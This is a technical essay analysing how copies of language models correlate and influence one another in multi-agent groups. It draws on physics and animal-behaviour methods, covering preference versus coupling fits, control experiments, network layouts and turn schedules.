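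Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a smaller pool of 15 models, errors on a mixed set of questions correlated at 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. In the full pool, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. The effective number of agents also depends only on correlations between pairs, so it can't be used to work out how often an entire group fails at once. Seventeen problems is a small number, and some of them may have wrong answer keys. Of the questions Fortuna and Bertalanič had flagged, they could check four, and the models were right on all four.

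Tieman and Markou provide a baseline for free text that researchers can use directly. They sampled 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, at temperature 1 and collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. Answers by the same model to the same prompt had an average embedding similarity of about 0.80. For a group of 50, that similarity gives a polarization of 0.90, so copies that have never communicated can score almost as high as a starling flock. The similarity of 0.3 assumed earlier for illustration would be far too low for copies answering the same open-ended question.

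### Genetically identical fish

Some animals are copies too. The Amazon molly is a small all-female freshwater fish whose offspring are clones of their mother. A female must mate with a male of a related species for her eggs to start developing, but he normally contributes no genes. Biologists use the species to study how much genetically identical individuals differ.

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, isolated mollies directly after birth in highly standardised tanks. They expected the fish to behave alike, but the fish developed substantial individual differences. More social contact while growing up did not change the size of these differences. According to *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, the fish already differ in activity on their first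 day of life, and these differences persist. It also lists similar findings in genetically identical fruit flies, inbred mice and clonal aphids.

Two later studies conclude that individuality begins before birth. *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* suggests that prenatal processes provide a "seed" for individuality, which continues to change throughout life. *Born This Way* finds that individuality also persists under ecological stress. One explanation for the early differences is that environmental variations too small for the experimenters to control have large effects on development.

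Biologists measure individuality by repeatability, the share of the variation in behaviour that comes from lasting differences between individuals. The formula is the same as for ρ, with individuals in place of questions. Copies of a language model with identical contexts have zero repeatability, because each copy has the same probabilities on every question and the random sampling of one answer does not affect the next. Ali's 12 experiments with separate seeds are consistent with this. Each pass through the questions can be treated as one copy, and a pass that got one borderline question right was not noticeably more likely to get others right.

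### Prompts, roles and memory

Raising the sampling temperature makes copies differ more, but it doesn't make them distinct individuals. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models, the spread of answers within teams rose from 0.10 to 0.44 powers of ten. The answers still centred on the same mistakes, and the teams' error changed by about 1% at most.

Prompts can create lasting differences between copies, since a copy that keeps its prompt is influenced by it on every question. The accidental change of wording gives a rough idea of the size of these differences. In the six models where it mattered most, differences between runs accounted for up to 11% of the error variance, much less than the questions did. When Fortuna and Bertalanič deliberately gave each agent a different method, such as comparing with a known quantity or narrowing down upper and lower bounds,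 the team's error fell by 4.6% and the common part by about 10%. The fall in the team's error was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of prompts tested.

A role such as "tester" is also a prompt that somebody chose, unlike a molly's individuality. Two testers with otherwise identical contexts are as interchangeable as any other copies, but two clonal sisters in matching tanks still differ from each other.

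Memory is the closest parallel to what happens in the fish. If an agent stores its answers and rereads them later, an early random choice becomes part of its context and can influence everything that follows. Two copies that began with the same text could then come to behave differently, and stay different, without anyone having planned it. Tieman and Markou argue that researchers should therefore compare whole configurations, including instructions, memory, tools and past interactions, but they tested only models without these additions.

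The molly experiments suggest how to test this. *Developmental arcs of plasticity in whole movement repertoires of a clonal fish* followed 45 genetically identical fish, each alone in its own tank, from their first full day of life to day 28. An equivalent test for agents would start 45 copies with the same text, give each its own memory and a long series of identical tasks, and measure whether differences between copies in the first tasks persist to the last.

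## Telling interaction from shared preference

Four copies of a model answer the same yes-or-no question without exchanging messages. A and B have read the same document, which supports "yes", and both answer "yes". C and D have read a different document, which supports "no", and both answer "no". If "yes" counts as +1 and "no" as −1, the group opinion is 0 and the deviations from it are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The connected correlation is 1 between A and B, 1 between C and D, and −1 for the other four pairs. These correlations come entirely from what the copies read, but a biologist who got the same numbers from two pairs of neighbouring midges would conclude that neighbours align with each other.

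Subtracting the group's average removes an outside influence only if it acts on every member alike, as a steady wind does. The documents push the two halves of the group in opposite directions, as opposing roles do, so the average should be taken and subtracted separately for each document's readers. This is harder when agents search for their own material, because each may have read a different set of documents.

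The same assumption fails for animals in an uneven environment. Their tracks can be correlated because they gather at the same resource, according to *Considering landscape heterogeneity improves the inference of inter-individual interactions from movement data*. *A wrap-around movement path randomization method to distinguish social and spatial drivers* randomises the recorded paths to separate encounters due to social attraction from those due to the terrain.

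### Preference and coupling on a lattice

Copies of a model also share preferences that don't come from any document. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, estimated how much of a group's agreement comes from such a preference and how much from influence between agents. He placed copies of one model on a square grid whose edges wrap around, so that each has four neighbours. Each copy's state is either "yes" (+1) or "no" (−1). The software picks a copy at random, shows it its neighbours' states, and asks which state it would like. The reply becomes its new state. The states don't answer any underlying question, and the copies have no memory.

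For each query, De Nobili recorded the reply and the sum k of the four neighbours' states, which can be −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. He then fitted a straight line to the log-odds of a "yes", ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the proportion of "yes" replies at each k:

log-odds(yes) = 2(h + Jk)

The shared preference h determines the reply when the neighbours are evenly split. The coupling J is the effect of each neighbour on the reply. The formula is exact for a magnet in the Ising model, with h and J already divided by the physical temperature. It is an approximation for language models, since the order of the neighbours in the prompt might also matter.

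De Nobili tested three small open models on grids with a side L of 10 to 35 agents, at sampling temperatures from 0.05 to about 3.2, using about a billion queries. The last column of the table shows how fast fluctuations grew with grid size.

| Model | Shared preference h | Coupling J | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 at the lowest temperature | 0.35 at the lowest temperature | 1.02 ± 0.05 |
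| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 2.7, falling to almost 0 at a temperature of 0.3 | about 0 throughout | 1.75 ± 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.3 at a temperature of 0.4, falling slowly | 0.1 to 0.2, very uncertain | 2.01 ± 0.04 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the strongest coupling of the three, but it is weak compared with the preference. If all four neighbours of a copy say "no", then k = −4, the log-odds are 2(2.8 − 0.35 × 4) = 2.8, and the copy still says "yes" 94% of the time. If all four say "yes", the copy says "yes" 99.98% of the time. With the same coupling but no preference, the copy would say "yes" 6% of the time when all four neighbours say "no" and 94% of the time when they all say "yes".

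De Nobili's units can be converted into those of De Marzo and colleagues. With four neighbours, k is four times the neighbours' average opinion, so the majority force β is 4J, or 1.4 here. In those units, the preference is h/(4J), which is 2. A group's average opinion can't be below −1, so when the preference is above 1, even a unanimous majority can't make the disfavoured answer the more likely one.

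The estimates for the lowest temperatures need some caution. If a copy says "yes" all 100 times that a certain k occurs, the log-odds are infinite, so De Nobili adds half a reply to each side, which gives ln 201, or 5.3. With 1,000 replies, all "yes", the same correction would give 7.6. So where a model almost never says "no", the fitted line depends partly on how often each k occurred. A grid of mostly "yes" replies has many cases of k = 4 and few of k = −4, which could produce a positive J even among copies that ignore their neighbours. If so, the true coupling is weaker still, which would strengthen De Nobili's conclusion.

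Growth exponents, a statistic borrowed from magnets, can be misleading. De Nobili measured fluctuations as the variance of |m|, multiplied by the number of agents and divided by the sampling temperature. He then compared how high this value peaked, as temperature varied, on grids of different sizes. In the two-dimensional Ising model, the peak grows in proportion to L^1.75, because near the ordering threshold a small change can spread across the entire lattice. Phi-4-mini's exponent is also 1.75, although its copies barely respond to their neighbours. De Nobili calls this a coincidence, caused by how suddenly the model's preference fades as the temperature rises.

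The match may be a coincidence, but the growth still needs an explanation, since independent agents would have an exponent of 0. It may come from the way he combined his runs. In half of them the software swapped the labels, recording a "yes" as −1, and he computed the variance of |m| over both halves together. On a 20 × 20 grid at a temperature of 1.2, Mistral 7B's group opinion was close to 1.0 with the normal labels and peaked at about −0.5 with the swapped ones. Values of |m| of 1.0 in one half and 0.5 in the other give a variance of 0.0625 even if nothing fluctuates within a run. For a 35 × 35 grid, this gives 1,225 × 0.0625 / 1.2, or about 64, while the measured peak was about 80. The contribution from a fixed difference between the halves also grows in proportion to L², which matches Mistral's exponent of 2.01. A smaller difference between runs could have had a similar effect on Phi-4-mini.

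De Nobili concludes that agreement in such groups is "amplified single-agent opinion", and that it is meaningful evidence only when h/J is about 1 or less. The first claim follows from his results for these models and this prompt, but the second doesn't. Copies with no preference and a strong majority force also become unanimous, because they follow whichever answer happens to be ahead early on, so their unanimity isn't evidence that the answer is right.

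### Five tests for agent groups

The regression needs many replies at every value of k, and it can't detect preferences that differ between agents, as in the two-documents example. The table shows how five tests that need fewer assumptions would turn out in three invented groups of 50 copies. In the first group, each copy prefers "yes" and says it with probability 0.9, whatever the others say. In the second, the copies have no preference but follow the majority with a force of 1.37. In the third, half of the copies have read P and half Q, and each gives its document's answer with probability 0.9, whatever the others say.

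| Test | Preference for "yes" | Following the majority | Two documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | m about 0.8 | m about 0.8 or −0.8 | m about 0, correlation 0.64 among readers of the same document |
| Swap the labels at random in each query | m about 0 | No change | No change |
| Remove all messages | No change | \|m\| about 0.11 | No change |
| Replace messages with ones from other runs | No change | \|m\| about 0.11 | No change |
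| Subtract each agent's average over many runs | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.64 | Correlation 0 |
| Change one agent's message | No effect | Others' answers shift slightly | No effect |

Swapping the labels removes the effect of a preference for a word. De Marzo and colleagues did this separately for each query, so the preference cancelled out within a run. With the values for Llama 3.1 8B, a copy whose four neighbours all share a state would then choose that state 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model's agreement under fixed labels is therefore almost entirely due to a preference for "yes".

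De Nobili instead kept the labels fixed throughout each run. If a model's only preference is for the word "yes", swapping the labels should reverse the sign of the result without changing its size. Mistral 7B's results were 1.0 and −0.5, so some other feature of the prompt must have mattered too, possibly the order of the two words. Swapping also can't remove a preference for what an answer means. A model that favours releasing software will choose "release" whether the prompt calls it option A or option B.

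*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adds a constant to the model's score for one of the two options, which some commercial interfaces allow, and varies it to estimate the model's own bias separately from the strength of interaction. The same method could cancel a bias h towards "yes". At sampling temperature τ, lowering the score for "yes" by 2hτ makes a copy of the model indifferent when its neighbours are evenly split, so any agreement that remains needs an explanation other than that bias.

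**Silent groups** receive the same prompts, roles and documents as the real group but no messages. They are usually the best baseline because they keep the real group's preferences, but they must have as many chances to revise their answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five GPT-4o agents reconsidered questions on which they had disagreed, and changed 37% of their answers without any information about their peers. Of the answers that were stable in this control, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer once the agents saw what their peers had chosen. These switches made up about 18% of all answers, half the share that changed without peer information. Some of them may also be due to chance, because an answer that stays the same in one silent revision could still change in the next.

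The silent agents should also write as much as the talking ones. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave each of eight copies of a Qwen3 model one of two private briefs on how to divide a public budget. In some runs, copies with the same brief then talked in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after, each copy filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. The measure was the sum of the absolute changes in its five trait scores.

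In two budget scenarios, this sum was 0.92 and 0.91 higher for copies that talked than for copies that only had the brief, roughly 0.18 points per trait. But the baseline was very low because the silent copies answered the questionnaire with the same prompt both times, so at a sampling temperature of 0 their scores didn't change at all. In another control, copies wrote privately for 30 rounds, using as many model calls as the talking copies. Their scores shifted by 0.69 and 0.71 more than the baseline, about three quarters of the effect of conversation. The remaining differences of 0.23 and 0.20 were not statistically significant. So most of the change came from each copy reading a long history of its own text, and copies that write alone can change a lot while remaining independent of one another.

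Giving each agent **messages from another run** separates the effect of reading from the effect of being connected. The agent still reads messages about the same question from copies of the same model, but nothing it writes reaches the agents it reads. In the majority-following group, half of the runs settle near 0.8 and half near −0.8. If every agent receives its messages from a different run, about half see a "yes" majority and half a "no" majority. Each still follows the majority it sees, so the group splits about evenly. If a group still agrees after this exchange, the agreement comes from a preference, or from arguments that persuade every copy in the same direction.

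*Who Convinced Whom* (2026) tested whether agents that change their answer after a peer's message settle on the new answer before writing any reasoning of their own. The experimenters replaced Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning with reasoning it had written for another question in the same subject. The difference between debate and solitary reflection disappeared, so it depended on the content of the reasoning.

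The other control compares a sender that was given false information with one that was not. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one of three agents received a false passage. On one set of questions, Llama-3.3-70B agents that had disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer 58% of the time. They adopted the answer of a peer with no passage 36% of the time, so the passage accounts for at most 22 percentage points. With only 38 such cases, the uncertainty range for that difference is −11 to 53 points.

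**Averaging over repeated runs** removes any lasting difference between agents, including differences caused by documents that stay the same from run to run. In the opening example, if each copy follows its document 90% of the time, subtracting each copy's average across runs leaves only random variation, and the correlation is 0. *Correlation functions as a tool to study collective behaviour phenomena* calls this approach a phase average, as opposed to a space average over the members of one configuration. Biologists often have to use a space average. *Statistical mechanics for natural flocks of birds* (2011) points out that researchers can't distinguish connected from non-connected correlations with a single snapshot of a flock.

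The documents, like the prompts, have to stay the same in every run, and each run must count as one observation. Zheng and colleagues had 64 talking copies in each scenario but only eight independent groups, and they rightly based their main statistical test on the groups.

Repeated runs can also start from different opinions. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real*, had agents rate claims from 0 to 100 and compared each group's final average with its initial one:

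final average = (1 − κ) · initial average + κ · p

Here p is the answer the model itself favours, and κ is how far the model pulls the group toward p. The value of κ is 0 if the final average rises one for one with the initial average, and 1 if the final average is always the same. When asked what percentage of the Earth is covered by water, groups of Qwen3.7-max ended near 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90, while groups of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept their starting average. On debatable claims such as the merits of remote work, the four models Yang tested stayed within about one point of the initial average. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ended about 46 points below the initial average, and Gemini's groups hardly moved.

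A κ near 0, which Yang treats as a sign of genuine averaging, is equally expected when agents ignore one another and keep their initial opinions, because the average doesn't change in either case. To tell the two apart, a researcher also has to check whether the agents' opinions moved closer together.

**Changing one agent's message** is the only one of the five that directly tests whether one agent's output alters another's. Similarly, Reynolds (2023) argues in *Mosquito swarms shear harden* that passive observation can't reveal a swarm's properties and that researchers have to disturb it in controlled ways. Yang varied the opinion that a single neighbour stated and measured how far the agent's own rating moved. For every 10-point change in the neighbour's opinion, the rating moved by 4.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2.8 for Qwen3.7-max, 2.5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 1.8 for GPT-5.5 and 1.5 for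 Claude Opus 4.8. So current frontier models do respond to one another. But an impersonal number had almost the same effect as a neighbour's opinion, which means that the agents treat that opinion much like any other piece of evidence.

The results of such an experiment depend heavily on its setting. GPT-5.5's response rose from 1.8 to 6.7 points when it had five neighbours instead of one. Yang then had groups of six agents discuss in free text. DeepSeek agents, the most responsive in the one-neighbour test, continued to disagree, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 agents, the least responsive, converged. A separate measure of how agents respond to a whole group's written arguments predicted convergence much better across 16 models (a correlation of −0.70 with the final spread of opinions).

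In large groups, the effect of one message is also hard to detect. If one of 50 majority-following agents switches from "yes" to "no" while m is 0.8, the group opinion that the others see falls by 0.04, and their probability of answering "yes" falls by about one percentage point. Detecting so small a change reliably takes roughly 14,000 replies with each version of the message. Changing many messages at once takes far fewer replies, but it shows only that the group influences its members, not how much influence each member has.

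### Groups that depart from their members' preferences

De Nobili's copies mostly did what they would have done alone, but Flint and colleagues found groups that did not. Their agents played the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents simultaneously pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds, including its partner's words. The prompt doesn't mention a larger population, so no agent has a reason to aim for agreement across the whole group. The software shuffles the order of the two words so that a preference for the first one listed doesn't favour either word.

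With two words and five rounds of memory, an agent can be in only 1,365 states. Flint and colleagues tabulated each model's probability of choosing either word in every state. Simulated agents then drew their words from the table instead of querying the model, which made it possible to study very large populations. The two methods agreed closely for the groups that could also be run with real models.

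The study tested 11 word pairs, mostly socially loaded ones such as "her" and "his", on GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. In groups of 24, some populations amplified the preference agents had before their first round. Others developed a strong preference although single agents had none, and some settled on the word that single agents favoured less. Single agents of all four models showed almost no preference between "her" and "his", yet QwQ-32B groups and Phi-4 groups converged on "her", while GPT-4o groups and Llama groups converged on "his".

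Flint and colleagues use "strong word" for the word that large groups favour. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the strong word was "African", which won in 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and 100% (to three digits) with 1,000. In a small group, a few lucky early matches can establish either word. In a large group, such accidents cancel out, and the outcome follows the average direction in which agents shift after a mixture of successes and failures.

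An outcome that becomes certain as the group grows is not by itself evidence of interaction. If independent agents each choose one word with probability 0.55, a majority chooses it 57% of the time among 3 agents, 63% among 11, 84% among 101 and 99.9% among 1,001. These percentages look much like Flint and colleagues' series. But 45% of the independent agents still use the other word, while practically all the interacting agents end up using the same one.

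The starting point also differs. Flint and colleagues called a model neutral only if its first choices were within about one percentage point of an even split, and GPT-4o met this standard for "White" and "African". If 101 agents each chose independently, with a 51% preference for one word, that word would have a majority in only about 58% of runs. The 98.1% therefore has to come from the rounds the agents played with one another.

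The direction still comes from the model. Suppose a copy with an empty memory picks either word half the time, but after a failed round picks "African" 60% of the time, whichever word it had used itself. Every copy shares this preference, just as De Nobili's copies share their preference for "yes". It would not show up in silent groups or single-agent tests, because it appears only after a failed round, but an interacting group would drift towards "African". So h depends on the context as well as the model, and interaction produces contexts that a single agent never encounters.

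Differences in experimental design explain most of the apparent conflict between the two studies. De Nobili's agents had no memory and no reason to match their neighbours, and the prompt asked what they would like. Flint and colleagues' agents gained points for matching and could see which of their attempts had failed. De Nobili also reports that changing the prompt can greatly change the balance between preference and coupling. His result is good evidence that agreement can arise with almost no interaction, but it rests on one minimal prompt and three models with at most 8 billion weights, so it is poor evidence of how often this happens. Flint and colleagues' models are larger but also date from 2024 and early 2025, and their largest populations are simulations based on stored probabilities.

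Both results weaken the case for treating agreement among many copies as evidence, but for different reasons. De Nobili's grids repeat one copy's opinion many times. The naming-game groups can settle on a word that no single copy favoured, but because of how the model reacts to failed rounds, not because the word is better. Results from a small trial also may not hold for a larger group. With the words "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent preferred "straight", and the preference reversed only in groups of six or more.

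## Designed communication networks and turn schedules

Biologists have to infer from movement tracks which birds respond to which, and this network changes whenever the birds change places. In most agent systems, a designer specifies the network as a list of which agents can read which other agents' messages. The designer also sets a turn schedule, which fixes when each agent acts and which earlier messages it sees. Both choices affect the group statistics, regardless of what the agents write.

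### Common designs

Most systems use one of a few layouts. In a chain, each agent reads only the agent before it. In a star, a coordinator instructs the other agents, who don't read one another. In a full exchange, every agent reads every other agent, and a debate repeats this for several rounds so that agents can revise their answers. On a shared board, agents write to and read from a common store, much as ants lay and follow a trail, but unlike the trail, entries remain unless the software deletes them.

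The layout affects how much the same agents agree. Suppose 51 agents choose between two equally attractive answers, and an agent repeats an answer it reads with probability 0.95. In the chain, the first agent picks at random, and in the star, the coordinator does. In the full exchange, all 51 pick at random, and then each adopts the majority's answer with probability 0.95. The table gives the typical size of the group opinion m (its root mean square) and the correlation between two agents over many runs.

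| Design | Typical size of m | Correlation between two agents |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.14 | 0 |
| Chain | 0.55 | 0.9 for neighbours, 0.35 at ten steps |
| Star | 0.90 | 0.81 between two workers |
| Full exchange, one revision | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Only the chain has any locality. The star and the full exchange have the same values, although workers in the star never read one another. Those workers agree because they all carry out one instruction from the coordinator. Averaging over repeated runs doesn't remove their correlation, because the coordinator's choice differs from run to run. The correlation disappears if the researcher compares only runs with the same instruction, which is easy to do with a log. On a shared board, the result also depends on who writes first, since early entries have the most readers.

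El and colleagues fit several published methods into this scheme. In Mixture-of-Agents, each agent reads all outputs of the previous round, which makes it a full exchange with only friendly ties. Systems that tell one agent to criticise another have something like unfriendly ties. In self-consistency methods, each agent sees only its own earlier answer, so the agents are not linked.

### Turn schedules

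Agents can act simultaneously in rounds, one after another in a fixed order, or one at a time in random order, as in the experiments of De Marzo and colleagues and De Nobili. The choice can determine whether a group ever agrees. Suppose A and B each copy the other's latest answer, and they start with +1 and −1. If they act simultaneously, then

s_A(t + 1) = s_B(t) and s_B(t + 1) = s_A(t)

| Round | Simultaneous: A, B | Alternating, A first: A, B |
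|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| 1 | −1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| 2 | +1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| 3 | −1, +1 | −1, −1 |

Suppose agent A starts with the answer +1 and agent B with -1, and each copies the other's answer on its turn. With simultaneous turns, they swap answers forever and the group opinion stays at 0. With alternating turns, they agree after one move, on -1 if A goes first and on +1 if B does. The schedule therefore determines both whether they agree and which answer they agree on.

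Two agents that update simultaneously can keep swapping choices even when their copying is noisy. If each copies the other with probability 0.95, the swapping stops only when exactly one of them fails to copy. This happens in 9.5% of rounds, so swapping lasts about ten rounds on average. Agreement breaks down at the same rate, so in the long run simultaneous agents agree half the time, no more often than two agents that have never communicated, whereas agents that alternate agree after 95% of turns.

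The same-round correlation between the simultaneous agents is therefore 0 in the long run, even though each depends almost entirely on the other. A's answers in even rounds and B's in odd rounds form one conversation, the remaining answers form another, and neither affects the other. The correlation between A's answer and B's previous answer is 0.9, so a researcher who compares successive rounds will find the coupling. Larger groups can split in the same way. A square grid of simultaneous agents that can't see their own earlier answers also holds two separate conversations, because if the grid is coloured like a chessboard, agents on black squares read only agents on white squares, and vice versa.

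Animals have no common clock. They act in continuous time and respond to what they perceived a moment ago. Suppose two birds each turn towards the other's heading at a rate of k times the angle between them, as they saw it d seconds earlier. The angle D then follows

dD/dt = −2k · D(t − d)

If k·d is below about 0.18, the birds' headings converge smoothly. Between 0.18 and 0.79 the birds overshoot, but the swings die out, and above 0.79 the swings grow. With a delay d of 0.1 seconds, k would have to be about eight per second for the swings to grow. The two agents that act simultaneously are an extreme case, because each corrects the entire difference at once, using information one full round old.

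### Permitted and effective networks

The designer's list of which agents can message each other is the permitted network. The effective network contains a link only where one agent changes another's output. It can be much smaller than the permitted network, because the software may cut off a long inbox, or the agent may ignore or misread what it receives. De Nobili's Phi-4-mini copies barely responded to their neighbours, so their effective network was almost empty. The effective network can also be larger, for example when two agents that can't message each other edit the same file. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) reports that an agent's response depends on how many contacts it has, so the strength of a link may vary too.

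El and colleagues' study (August 2026) provides the best measurements of the gap. Its main part has 9,600 groups, four for each combination of four models, 60 questions and ten networks. In the random networks, each agent had ties to 3.5 others on average. All agents acted simultaneously in each of the eight rounds. Each agent had two inboxes, which the prompt labelled as sources the agent "tends to agree with" and "tends to disagree with". Agents had to give a gut answer without reasoning, and the prompt didn't include their own previous answer. El and colleagues kept only the questions on which agents' answers varied most, so the results don't show how often groups change their minds about ordinary questions.

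Their rule for the next answer has three coefficients for social influence, which reduce to two weights:

P(+1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), with h = g + w_F · S_F + w_U · S_U

g is the agent's own leaning, estimated from its profile and the question. S_F is the sum of its friendly contacts' current answers, and S_U is the same sum for its unfriendly contacts. If the unfriendly label worked as intended, w_U would be negative.

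| Model | Friendly, mathematics | Unfriendly, mathematics | Friendly, politics | Unfriendly, politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.03 | 0.18 | 3.00 | −0.47 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1.76 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94 | 0.36 | 2.34 | 0.32 |

Only one of the eight unfriendly weights is clearly negative. On a mathematics problem, a Gemma agent with one contact and no leaning of its own would give the contact's answer 78% of the time if the tie was friendly and 67% if it was unfriendly. So most ties that the designers labelled as disagreement still made agents more likely to agree.

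Some of this pull may be an artefact. The estimate of g uses only three numbers to describe the profile and three to describe the question, so it will miss some of the preferences that all copies share. Those preferences also show up in the contacts' answers, so the fit counts them as influence. The difference between the two weights is more reliable, because El and colleagues assigned friendly and unfriendly ties at random. On mathematics the difference is 2.85 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.52 for Gemma, so the labels had little effect on Gemma's answers.

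El and colleagues use the weights to explain the groups' behaviour. Unfriendly ties were too weak to keep two camps apart, so groups tended towards consensus. On mathematics, contacts with the correct answer had more influence. For GPT-4o-mini, the weight of a friendly contact was 3.2 if its answer was right and 2.9 if it was wrong. In all four models, more groups switched from a wrong majority to a right one than from a right majority to a wrong one.

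On political statements, three of the four models drifted to the right. The share of groups with a right-leaning average rose from 75% to 96% for Gemma, from 52% to 67% for Qwen and from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o-mini, while Llama's stayed near 53%. This result is based on only twelve statements.

### Predicting an unseen network

A designer would like to predict how a network will behave before running it. El and colleagues fitted their rule on random networks and tested it on new random networks, square grids, triangular grids and "low-rank" networks, whose table of ties has only ten independent rows. On their scale, a rule that always predicts no change scores 50. For GPT-4o-mini, predictions of the next round scored 85 to 98 across all four kinds of network, while predictions of all eight rounds from the starting opinions alone scored 60 to 89. This is impressive for such a simple rule, but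 both grids had only friendly ties, so they didn't test the weaker part of the fit.

How much the network matters depends on the model. El and colleagues also fitted a rule that ignores network ties and has each agent respond to the group's average opinion. Over eight rounds, this rule scored 56 to 63 for GPT-4o-mini, well below the full rule on most networks. But for Gemma on mathematics problems, the two rules scored 68.3 and 68.4 on unseen random networks.

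In the mixed group of 64 GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents, the simpler rule scored higher than the full rule over eight rounds of mathematics (70.9 against 67.4). El and colleagues call the full rule the best method for this group because it predicts the next round better (80.0 against 75.0). The experiment used the same network for fitting and testing, so it provides no evidence about unseen networks. Even a perfect rule couldn't predict every group's outcome, because repeats with the same agents, question and network often ended differently.

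El and colleagues also tested groups without a common clock, in which GPT-4o-mini agents reconsidered their answers at random moments, once every two rounds on average. At each turn, an agent sent its contacts its current answer before choosing a new one, so they learned of a change only at the agent's next turn. The researchers fitted a continuous-time version of their rule to these runs. It predicted 78.5% of later opinions on political statements and 65.9% on mathematics problems, more than any baseline.

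The margin was small, however, since assuming that nobody ever changes their mind gave 76.9% and 65.0%. The fit shows that the same kind of formula can describe both schedules, but it doesn't test whether weights from simultaneous groups predict groups with random turns.

It also doesn't show whether the agents flipped back and forth less. In the simultaneous groups, agents that changed sides more than twice were the second most common type in most settings, after agents that never changed sides. El and colleagues acknowledge that simultaneous updates can cause oscillations, so some of these agents may have been trading answers like A and B.

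### Agents that choose their own roles

Some recent systems let the agents decide part of the structure. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared four arrangements in a project of more than 20,000 runs with eight models and 4 to 256 agents. The scores below come from a trial with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents. A separate language model scored their solutions from 0.25 to 1.

| Arrangement | What an agent knows when it acts | Who chooses its role | Score |
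|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The coordinator's plan | The coordinator | 0.640 |
| Sequential | The finished work of all agents before it | The agent | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | The roles that all agents say they intend to take | The agent | 0.510 |
| Shared | Who took which role in earlier tasks | The agent | 0.503 |

The arrangement that gave agents the most freedom performed worst. In the best one, agents chose their own roles but acted in an order set by the designer. With 16 agents on complex tasks, Sequential also beat Coordinator for each of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 0.875 with Sequential and 0.767 with Coordinator. Dochkina argues that neither full control nor full freedom is best.

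The turn schedule explains the ranking at least as well. In Shared, all agents choose at once without seeing each other's choices, and Dochkina attributes its low score to duplicated roles. This is the same tie that occurs when two copies both switch jobs or both stay. In Sequential, each agent can see which jobs others have already done, so no tie arises. Sequential and Coordinator also differ in both who picks the roles and what each agent knows, so comparing them can't show that freedom itself improved the work.

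In a test that varied only whether agents could choose their roles, the effects were smaller and went in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with free roles than with fixed ones (0.594 against 0.574), while GLM-5 did worse (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina concludes that self-organization works only above a certain level of capability. Two models are weak evidence for a threshold, especially since GLM-5 and the stronger DeepSeek v3.2 both gained 12% from Sequential over Coordinator. The tasks were artificial, and Dochkina notes that judges of this kind may prefer longer answers.

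### Agents that choose whom to follow

Chirper.ai is a social network like X on which every account is a language-model agent. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents between April 2023 and May 2024. Each agent remembers its past actions and repeatedly chooses from a menu that includes posting, searching, replying, and following or unfollowing others, so the agents themselves, rather than a designer, decide who follows whom.

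When agents choose their own contacts, connected agents may resemble each other for at least two reasons. Two agents that follow each other and both post about cats may have connected because of that shared interest (homophily), or one may have started posting about cats after reading the other (social influence). A snapshot of the network looks the same in both cases. Flocks have a similar problem, because birds on the same course stay close together and birds on different courses drift apart. Neighbours would therefore be somewhat aligned even if no bird ever turned to match another.

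Hashemi and Macy used timing to separate homophily from influence. They measured the similarity of two agents as the cosine between the average embeddings of their posts. Agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents when they connected, which suggests homophily. Among connected agents, similarity then grew about sixfold within a year, which suggests influence. It grew in the same way among 4,805 agents whose creators had given them no initial description, so those descriptions can't be the whole explanation. Hashemi and Macy say their work is descriptive and doesn't establish causes.

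Timing doesn't cleanly separate influence from a preference for similar agents. An agent can search for posts, browse popular ones and reply to strangers, so it may have read another agent for weeks before following it, and their similarity when they connect may already include influence. Later growth in similarity isn't clear evidence of influence either. If agents unfollow those who differ from them, the ties that last a year will connect similar agents even if no agent has changed. The whole population may also have grown more alike. Hashemi and Macy found that a detector identified the posts as machine-written more easily over time, which would fit such a trend. Comparing connected pairs with pairs of the same age that never connected would help to rule out this population-wide trend as the explanation.

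The sixfold growth may also be smaller than it sounds. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the average must have started at 0.17 or less, and a ratio with so small a starting value is sensitive to the choice of embedding model.

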